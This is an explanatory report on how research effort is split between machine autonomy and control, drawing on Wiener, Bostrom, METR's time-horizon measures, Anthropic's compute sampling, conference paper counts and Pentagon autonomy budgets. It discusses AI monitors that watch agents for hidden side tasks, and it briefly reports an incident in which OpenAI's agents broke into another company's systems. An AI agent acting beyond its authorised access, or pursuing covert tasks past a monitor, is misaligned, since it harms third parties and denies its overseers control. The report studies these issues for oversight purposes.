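# The priority of machine autonomy research and of research on controlling it

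## Machine autonomy, control, and the question of priority

Research on machine autonomy aims to build machines that can act without a person directing each step, such as driverless cars, weapons that select their own targets, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with code, web browsers and other software. Research on control aims to keep such machines under human direction. Companies and governments fund both, and both draw on limited supplies of money, skilled people and computing capacity ("compute"). The question of priority is how much of each resource should go to control, and whether control should have first claim. People have asked versions of this question since at least 1960.

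### Autonomy

In everyday speech, an autonomous machine is one that works without an operator. The control engineer Panos Antsaklis gave a more exact definition in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020). In his definition, a machine is autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can reach all the goals under any of those uncertainties without outside help. The uncertainties are whatever may vary or go wrong in the machine and around it. They matter as much as the goals, because if designers knew everything about a machine and its surroundings, they could write out every step beforehand. An autonomous car is much harder to build than an airport train on fixed rails because a car in a city has to deal with pedestrians, bad weather and drivers who change lanes without warning.

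Antsaklis treats autonomy as a matter of degree. He writes the level of autonomy as L = M_G × M_U, where M_G measures the number, complexity and importance of the machine's goals, and M_U measures the uncertainties under which it still reaches them. He also writes it as L = M_G / M_I, where M_I measures the outside interventions the machine needs, so a machine that reaches the same goals with less help is more autonomous. He simply assumes that M_I is inversely proportional to M_U. Antsaklis admits that machines with different goals are hard to compare, so the formula is better for ranking similar machines than for measuring the autonomy of a single machine.

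The definition leaves open whether an autonomous machine is also free from outside control. For example, a clothes dryer with only a timer does its job if somebody guesses the right time. A dryer with a moisture sensor copes with loads of unknown wetness, and so has a higher degree of autonomy. But its owner can still force it to run at a fixed heat, as Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. The override leaves the sensor and program intact, so the dryer is as competent as before, but a person now decides the heat. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the capacity to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control.

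People may allow a machine to do less on its own than it is capable of, or more. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than their managers allowed, because a failure would have cost so much, and a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use over-trust for the reverse, when people let a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its competence. They also object to putting autonomy on any single scale, since one machine may rank low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation. Antsaklis's definition survives this objection because it already ties autonomy to particular goals and circumstances. But the objection is a reason not to call one machine "more autonomous" than another without naming the task.

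### Control, and why autonomy does not bring it

For the priority question, control means people's ability to direct a machine (set its goals and limits), see what it does, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it. The dryer's dial, display, heat override and off button provide these four abilities. Control engineers use the word differently. When Antsaklis writes that every autonomous system is a control system, he means that it contains some mechanism for steering itself towards its goals. A machine can do this very well while its owner has no control over it in the first sense.

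His formula also shows why more autonomy does not bring more control. M_I is the number of interventions a machine needs. Control depends on the interventions people are able to make, which are not in the formula. An engineer who cuts the needed interventions from a hundred a day to one may keep the off switch, improve it or leave it out, and the level of autonomy is the same in all three cases.

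In practice the situation is probably somewhat worse, because people who seldom step in have fewer chances to learn what the machine is doing. Bradshaw and colleagues describe operators who cannot observe or understand a highly capable machine, and in the worst case cannot redirect it when something fails, even where designers have matched its freedom well to its competence. Greater capability may well make a machine easier to direct, since it can cope with loosely worded instructions, but it does not automatically make the machine easier to observe or stop.

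The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, added an argument from speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines already acted much faster than people over a limited range of operations, so people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished, when criticism would be useless. He made this argument while granting that people can perhaps, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build.

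Wiener argued that human action works by feedback, so to avert a disaster people need a way to change the machine's course and need to know when to use it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. An off switch is therefore of little use by itself. If a machine handles its data faster than its operators can follow, Wiener warned, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He concluded that understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as their performance, and that where people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

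Wiener's best evidence was the checkers program, which could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. This shows that a machine can surpass its maker's skill at a task, but not that it can escape its maker's control. His bottle factory example is more relevant. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Even a slow machine can do this kind of damage if it acts faster than its owner learns of the results.

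The argument applies fully only to actions that people cannot undo, and Wiener wrote of action "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene. It also depends on a human doing the monitoring. Fuses and automatic brakes have long reacted at machine speed, and a second AI system can monitor the first. This solves the problem of slow human reflexes, but people must then be able to trust the second system's judgement.

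### Capability, control and safety research

Capability research is meant to let machines do more, or do it faster or with less help. Control research is meant to keep autonomous machines under human direction. It includes alignment training (training a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), oversight and monitoring of what a model does, interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), and containment (limiting what a model can reach). Some researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, for safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them, but the wider sense is more useful for questions of funding. Safety research is a broader category that, by some counts, also includes work against misuse by people and work on robustness (reliable performance under unusual or hostile conditions). Most available counts cover safety research, so they tend to overstate the amount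 of control research.

The definitions are based on purpose, and real projects often serve more than one. For example, an engineer might enable a vehicle to detect a failing sensor and switch to a spare. If the system also reports the fault, this helps the people in charge see what is wrong. But Antsaklis lists failure detection and reconfiguration among the ways to raise a system's autonomy, because the vehicle can now continue where it once needed human help. The same code could therefore be funded from the budget for autonomy research or the budget for control research.

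Monitoring is control research by any definition, but improving it may still depend on capability research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had one model review another's actions and flag any sign that the second model was pursuing a task in addition to the one it had been given. In METR's *February 2026 progress report*, detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. One obvious way to improve the monitor is to use a stronger model, but capability research produces both stronger monitors and stronger agents to monitor.

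A filter that blocks requests for help in making a pathogen shows how control and safety research overlap. Everyone counts it as safety research, but it targets malicious users, and the model it guards may be entirely obedient. If the developer applies the same filter to what the model does on its own initiative, it becomes a control measure. Classifying such projects would require knowing what each team was trying to achieve, and the team and its funders might give different answers.

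### The claim that control should come first

Wiener asked for equal pace and did not discuss budgets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a rule about order. In a 2002 essay on existential risks, and at greater length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that guard against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom thought that if research continues at all, people will sooner or later obtain most of the important technologies within reach, so permanently banning one is rarely an option. Policy can more easily influence the order in which technologies arrive, and this order matters because protection may be needed before the danger appears.

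Under the rule, research on controlling autonomous machines gets a fair share and is also done first. The rule's weakness is that someone has to tell in advance which work is protective, as the fault detector illustrates. A control method that makes a machine reliable enough to sell will bring more such machines into use.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI. Thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. The letter called for more research on making AI systems do what people want. The attached research agenda, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, included a section on control, meaning people's ability to correct a system after it has begun to operate. The letter took up only the second half of Bostrom's rule, asking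 for more protective work but not for anyone to slow down. This probably helped it gather signatures from people whose careers lay in capability research. Calls to pace development by deliberately slowing capability research revive the first half.

Events have since pushed developers in the same direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's safety and alignment work grew faster after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems.

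### How fast autonomy is growing

METR also maintains the best-known measure of what agents can do unaided. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, which quantifies Wiener's first premise.

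The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months and a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, then a leading OpenAI model. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimate with a larger suite of 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The next measurement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), included some far longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information,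 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, whereas it slightly more than triples if it doubles every seven months.

How far these results apply to work outside the test is in dispute. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. In Antsaklis's terms, longer tasks enlarge the goals but leave the uncertainty small. Performance drops when the machine has to handle more uncertainty. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by sight. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in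 the November tests, and its staff judged none of them useful. The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noise in them might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), goes further and argues that data from inside the companies contradict the benchmark. He has a strong case about the current level of capability. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks without help, and those tasks are much shorter than a work week. The same data support him less on the trend, since the figure for March was 23%, and success on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Naam replies that progress looks much slower if the threshold is 80% success, and high reliability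 is what matters to anyone who has to rely on the results. If an agent succeeds at a week's work only half the time, someone also has to be able to tell which results are good.

### Two separate questions

Wiener's condition compares two rates, and METR's chart shows one of them. A complaint that control is falling behind can therefore be about either allocation or results. The first complaint is that the control share, the fraction of a given total of compute, staff, papers or money that goes to control research, is too small. The second is that people are losing the ability to direct, see, correct and stop the machines they build, regardless of spending. Whether the split is right and what would make control keep up are separate questions, because spending more may not improve results. A developer could triple its control share and gain little if nobody knows how to check work that the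 checker could not have done. A cheap and dependable method of supervision would let developers achieve a lot with a small share, so long as they had reason to use it.

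## How much compute, staff and money control research receives

No single figure exists for the share of resources that control research receives. Several partial counts exist, but nearly all of them cover safety research as a whole. They range from about 3% of employees at four leading companies to about 8% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Averaging them would make no sense because they are fractions of different totals.

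### Compute

The best figures for compute come from one AI developer, Anthropic, and cover one week. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development (R&D) AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer allocates its compute. For the last of these, Anthropic sampled its own compute use from 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety work. In the part of that R&D that AI drove, safety work took about 12% of the compute, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

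Mint, Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) all report 12% as safety's share within AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) misreported it as the share of all AI R&D compute that AI-driven work used. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* was less precise, saying that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The figures cover only R&D compute, and monitoring is only one part of safety work.

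Safety work used 6% of all R&D compute and 12% of the compute in AI-driven R&D, so AI-driven R&D can have used at most about half of the total. With a larger share, its safety projects alone would have used more than 6% of all R&D compute. If its share was a quarter, AI-driven safety projects used 3% of all R&D compute. Human-driven safety projects used the other 3%, which was 4% of the compute in human-driven R&D.

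We can only guess why safety's share is higher in the AI-driven part. People presumably still plan and launch the largest training runs. These runs count as capability work and use many chips, so they would lower safety's share of the part that people direct. Agents may also be well suited to some kinds of safety work, such as running large batches of tests.

The result depends on how the company sorts its projects. Soni reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. The vehicle's fault detector would count as capability work under this rule. If another 4% of R&D compute went to such projects, splitting it evenly would raise safety's share from 6% to 8%. However, Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations under Anthropic's safety category, and developers use evaluations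 to look for skills that a malicious user could exploit as well as for misbehaviour by the model. The control share is therefore probably lower than the safety share under the same sorting rule, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A team that studies the internals of a finished model may need a small fraction of the chips that trained it, so a 6% share of compute could support a much larger share of the company's researchers. But some control methods need more compute as models grow, such as alignment training on a frontier model or a strong monitor that reads everything an agent does. Anthropic's argument is also partly circular, since a team that expects few chips will propose experiments that need few.

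The 6% figure covers only one week, so a large training run that began or ended in mid-July could have moved it by several points without any change in the safety teams' work. Anthropic is the only source for the figure so far, and a single measurement cannot show a trend. The company plans to publish the measures regularly and bring in outside evaluators to monitor them. It also expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to pace their work.

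The 6% also leaves out the compute that serves customers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the company's accounts to estimate that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Elsewhere the paper puts the maximum share for customers at 27 to 38%, which would leave at least 62 to 73% for other uses. Those include research, model development, internal needs and presumably people who use Claude for free. If all of that compute went to R&D, safety's 6% would be roughly 4% of Anthropic's total. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines spending over a longer period with chip use in one week.

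The filing, as Gan quotes it, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that managers direct among these uses. Managers therefore decide what share goes to safety, and they could move the same chips to other work next week, within any limits that particular leases and buildings impose.

Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find. Gan's model of a frontier developer assumes a starting safety share of 5%, and the only support Gan could cite was Anthropic's sample week. In 2023 OpenAI promised to put 20% of the compute it had secured by then into aligning superintelligent systems, but the pledge does not show how much it actually used for that work.

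### Staff

A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, asked the leading developers how many of their people worked on safety, and they declined to say. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. It estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4%.

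Glass.ai searched widely, looking at people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that reward people for reporting flaws) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. It counted computer security and keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis as safety work, though neither is mainly about directing or stopping an autonomous machine. It will also have missed people who do safety work but don't mention it online. The broad definition raises the count and the missed people lower it, and the column doesn't give enough information to judge which error is larger.

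OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better number. OpenAI said its teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind described its team as extensive. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so a count of safety staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. This classification problem is real, but Anthropic sorted its compute by purpose, with an explicit rule for projects that served both aims, and could presumably sort its employees' time the same way.

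The columnist takes the companies' silence as a hint that safety may not be the priority they claim. Their silence is weak evidence of this, because the columnist also describes them as secretive about training methods and data, which are certainly priorities.

The safety share of staff depends on the choice of total as much as the share of compute does. The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of them did research or engineering, and all 373 safety staff were in that half, safety staff would make up nearly 7% of technical staff, close to Anthropic's share of R&D compute. If Glass.ai had also missed half the safety staff, the share would be nearly 14%. Neither assumption is far-fetched, so the count supports "a small minority" better than any exact percentage.

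Headcount is a poor guide to how much work gets done. The column mentions that a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of some 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. It also mentions that one person was the main author of the 84-page document of principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The columnist offers these as signs of thin staffing, but they also show that a few able people can do a great deal. AI agents now do some of the work too. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, by the company's count in Soni's report.

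### Papers

Published research is easier to count. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026 (for 2026, only ICML and ICLR have taken place). A language model classified every paper by its title and abstract, and put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026.

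The number of conference papers on subjects other than safety grew from about 2,700 in 2019 to about 11,000 in 2026. That increase was about eight times the increase in safety papers. Not all of the non-safety papers were capability research, since some were about fairness or the reliability of narrow systems.

Silva (2026) made a separate count of papers by topic in *Whose Safety?*, a study of whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the safety papers named Black communities in their abstracts. The count covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including several on language processing and three on ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they outnumbered papers on AI ethics for the first time.

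The two series agree closely in the years they share. This is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent, because they share many papers and both relied on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In Silva's count, one model screened all the papers and kept 3,172 as possible safety research, and a second confirmed the 2,182 in which safety was at least an equal goal. To check the labels, Silva repeated both steps on samples with a model from another developer. The two systems agreed on 85% of papers about whether safety was central enough. Much of this agreement could come from chance, since most screened papers pass that test. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Where the systems disagreed, a human reviewer sided with the original label in 29 of 34 cases.

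The growth is real, but safety's share depends on which papers are counted as safety research. It is 4.6% of Silva's whole collection if every paper that passed the first screen counts, and 3.1% if only the confirmed papers do.

Both counts also sort safety papers by topic, which allows a rough estimate of control research.

| Main topic of the paper | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva: ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
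|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Control, in the narrow sense | 9 | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Scalable oversight means methods by which people or weaker models supervise a more capable system. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and adversarial robustness is resistance to such attacks. Control in the narrow sense covers only safeguards against an uncooperative model.

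The first five rows together cover control research in the wider sense, and they make up 58% of safety papers in the first count and 59% in the second. This estimate is crude, because some red-teaming papers also bear on control and some interpretability papers have little to do with it. By this estimate, control research made up about 2% of all papers accepted over these years. If the mix of safety topics in 2026 was the same as in the whole period, control research made up nearly 5% of that year's papers.

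Most of that is interpretability and alignment training. Far fewer papers study how people supervise a capable machine, notice that it is misbehaving and contain it. The rows for oversight, monitoring and narrow control total 226 papers in the first count, about one in 250 of all papers the conferences accepted, and 133 in Silva's. Conference counts understate these fields, because much of the work appears as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. But the shortage also shows in the kinds of evidence Silva recorded. Nearly 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in actual use, so the papers offer little evidence of how human supervisors cope with real machines.

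A larger problem with using conference papers to measure priority is that frontier developers publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. The total therefore leaves out the most relevant capability work, and safety's share of the effort at the frontier is probably below 8.3%.

The same defect affects attempts to rank companies by what they publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's publications index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the subject was safety. Finke then fitted a curve to the share of each company's publications that were about safety over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline surprised Finke, because people concerned with AI safety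 generally believe that Anthropic devotes the most to it.

The finding about Anthropic is probably an artefact. Readers of Finke's post pointed out that the count had left out a separate alignment blog where the company publishes much of its safety work, and Finke agreed that a second version should include it. Another reader objected that DeepMind's safety share looks low because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. The same reader thought that public data could not answer the question, since so little frontier capability work is published. Finke had expected successful results to appear after a delay of about six months. The reader's view is more convincing, because a count of publications covers only what a company is willing to show, and companies have good commercial reasons to show safety work and keep their other research private.

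### Money

Outside the companies, most of the private money for safety research has come from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 120 credit it in their acknowledgments, while ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund and eight the Future of Life Institute. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Depending on a single funder is risky because the funder's view of which problems matter will shape what people study. But the 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, and only roughly a quarter of safety papers in the same conference data are linked to any of the specialised organisations and funders. Universities and ordinary science grants presumably paid for much of the rest.

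Government money goes mainly through institutes that test AI systems. In 2023 the United Kingdom provided £100 million for a taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and then, in 2025, the AI Security Institute. The institute's budget is about £66 million a year. In July 2025 it and several partners also opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. The institute's American counterpart began with much less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. Both institutes also study whether models could help people make weapons or break into computers, so neither budget is solely for control research.

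China appears to have no private funder comparable to Open Philanthropy. Safety researchers there depend on universities, companies and state-backed laboratories, most of which also want more capable systems. This makes independent criticism harder to fund, although the state could expand the field quickly if it chose to. Chinese developers' own spending is even less visible than that of American developers. Finke reports a common belief that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba devote the least to safety, but did not count these companies' publications.

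All these sums are small compared with what the developers spend. OpenAI expected its compute bill for 2026 to reach $50 billion, three times the previous year's, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that Epoch AI cites in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One percent of that is $500 million, several times the UK institute's yearly budget.

How small safety spending looks depends on the total it is compared with. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending, for example, would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $24 billion a year. If two-thirds of this pays for R&D, in line with Gan's range, R&D compute costs $16 billion a year. If safety work uses 6% of that compute all year, its share costs a little under $1 billion. Research pay is the least certain figure, assumed here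 to be $2 billion, enough for 2,000 people at $1 million each.

| Anthropic's safety compute (about $1 billion a year) as a share of | Size of the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres | about $1 trillion (Epoch AI) | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's compute for R&D | about $16 billion | 6% |
| Anthropic's research pay | $2 billion (assumed) | 50% |

The first and last rows are both accurate, but the first makes safety research look too small and the last makes it look too large. The first compares one company with the whole world. Five companies of the same size that devoted the same share of their resources to safety would bring the figure to 0.5%. Even that would be misleading, because Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other things,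 such as the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Adding military and vehicle programmes to the total would make safety look smaller still. The last row counts the cost of chips for safety research but leaves chips out of the total, although they are the main expense of capability research. The middle row is the most useful for judging priority, because both of its numbers come from the same pool, which the same managers divide.

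### Growth, and the scarcer input

Safety's share of conference papers has risen every year since 2021. The amount of compute for safety has almost certainly risen too, because developers have so much more compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a developer grew at this rate and kept safety at 6% of R&D compute, its safety teams and the rest of R&D would both get four times as much compute each year. Starting from a total of 100 units, safety would go from 6 to 24 in a year and the rest from 94 to 376.

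Nobody outside the companies knows whether safety's share of compute or staff is rising. Anthropic has published figures for one week, Glass.ai has made one estimate, and the OpenAI pledge shows that an announced share is a poor guide to later years. The growth in safety papers doesn't establish that the share is rising either, because people with no tie to the dedicated safety organisations write a growing proportion of them. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to such an organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available.

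How much more money the field could use depends partly on how quickly it can find trained people. The number of safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 999 in 2026, which would be unlikely if such people were very scarce and slow to train. Machine-learning researchers can evidently change subject once the new subject is respectable and they have models to study. But they have moved mainly into interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, where a doctoral student can get a result with a published model and a standard test. It is harder for a newcomer to study how to supervise thousands of agents inside a company.

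Money does not look like the main constraint inside the large developers. Anthropic's roughly $1 billion of safety compute, divided among the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found, comes to more than $8 million per person. Even if the company has four times as many safety staff, each has about $2 million of compute a year, which is probably more than the company pays them. A developer in this position can afford to hire more safety researchers if it wants them and can find them. Groups outside the companies often have the opposite problem. A university group may have capable students but no way to run experiments on a frontier model.

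The supply of experienced mentors also limits how fast the field could absorb a large gift. Another $1 billion a year would pay for 1,000 researchers at $1 million each, nearly three times as many as Glass.ai found at the four companies together. At $200,000 each, a more likely cost in a university or a nonprofit, it would pay for 5,000. New researchers need someone to choose their problems and judge their results in the first years. MATS, a fellowship programme that places newcomers with experienced mentors, led 48 of the conference safety papers, more than any other organisation in the count, which suggests that much of the training depends on a fairly small group of mentors. A funder who tried to spend the whole sum at once would probably get a lot of work on whatever was easiest to start.

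Spending the money on compute would avoid the hiring problem, but extra compute brings diminishing returns when there are too few good experiments to run. Gan assumes that doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute. Gan chose this figure to make the model work, and the true one could be much higher or lower. It would change a good deal if AI agents could do more of the research. Developers could then get more safety work done by adding compute, and the scarce people would be those who can tell whether the agents had done it properly.

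## Spending on autonomy and on its testing in weapons and vehicles

The United States publishes its defence budget and has separate offices to oversee weapons tests and car safety. Outsiders can therefore use official records to check part of how spending is split between autonomy and control, which they cannot yet do for AI companies. The records describe the machines in some detail but contain much less about how the machines are tested.

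### What the Pentagon asks for

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own section, according to a senior official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The section came to $13.4 billion in a budget of nearly $1 trillion. Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion of it, surface vessels for $1.7 billion and ground systems for only $210 million, as Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports. The money is spread across 348 budget lines, according to Sherman (2025), *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*. The total includes remotely operated machines, even drones that a pilot steers throughout the flight, so it overstates spending on autonomy as Antsaklis defines it.

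For 2027 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked for more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, triple the 2026 amount. Most of this would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon created in 2025 to speed up mass production of unmanned systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000%. That percentage is misleading because part of the rise comes from regrouping existing spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance, and put their cost at $53.6 billion. That is still four times the $13.4 billion of 2026.

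Congress may not provide the $53.6 billion, which depends on a separate budget bill that the Senate could pass by simple majority. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that this bill appears to have hit a dead end. The Senate Appropriations Committee's ordinary defence bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, although other parts of the bill may fund more of them.

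The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists requests of $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, development and testing. The full $74 billion request equals about a tenth of the two combined. Much of it would buy finished machines, so it does not measure spending on capability research.

Neither year's headline figures separate spending on testing from spending on building. One reason is that under US law each weapons programme pays for its own operational tests, so the money for testing is spread across the same hundreds of budget lines as the money for the weapons. Calculating the share of military autonomy spending that goes to control would require examining each programme's accounts.

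### The operational test office

The armed services test whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation gives guidance, oversees the tests and independently assesses the results. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. His Department of Defense memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that a review had found redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons.

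The office had 94 people and was to keep 46, according to Military Times (2025). The memorandum also ended its authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report of an 80% budget cut. If both numbers are right, the office's annual budget fell from about $375 million to about $75 million. The larger sum was less than 3% of the 2026 autonomy request, and it had to cover ships, missiles and everything else on the office's list.

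That list had 173 weapon programmes in 2025, an average of fewer than two per staff member before the cuts and nearly four after them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that some processes had become simpler but that the testing office had lost capacity. Staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

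The staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, and GAO's summary does not trace any failed weapon to the cuts. But the loss of capacity can be measured without relying on their opinion. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the change could get weapons into service sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

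A smaller office, the Responsible AI Division, helps teach weapons developers the Pentagon's guidelines on AI. In 2023 it received permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, according to another GAO review described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive sets conditions for developing and using these weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon, as an official explained to Breaking Defense (2023).

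Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A person does not have to approve every shot. A commander may exercise enough judgment by choosing the place, time and kind of target, depending on the weapon and the situation. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, summarised the procedures as meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and can be stopped. Senior officials review a weapon before development begins and again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

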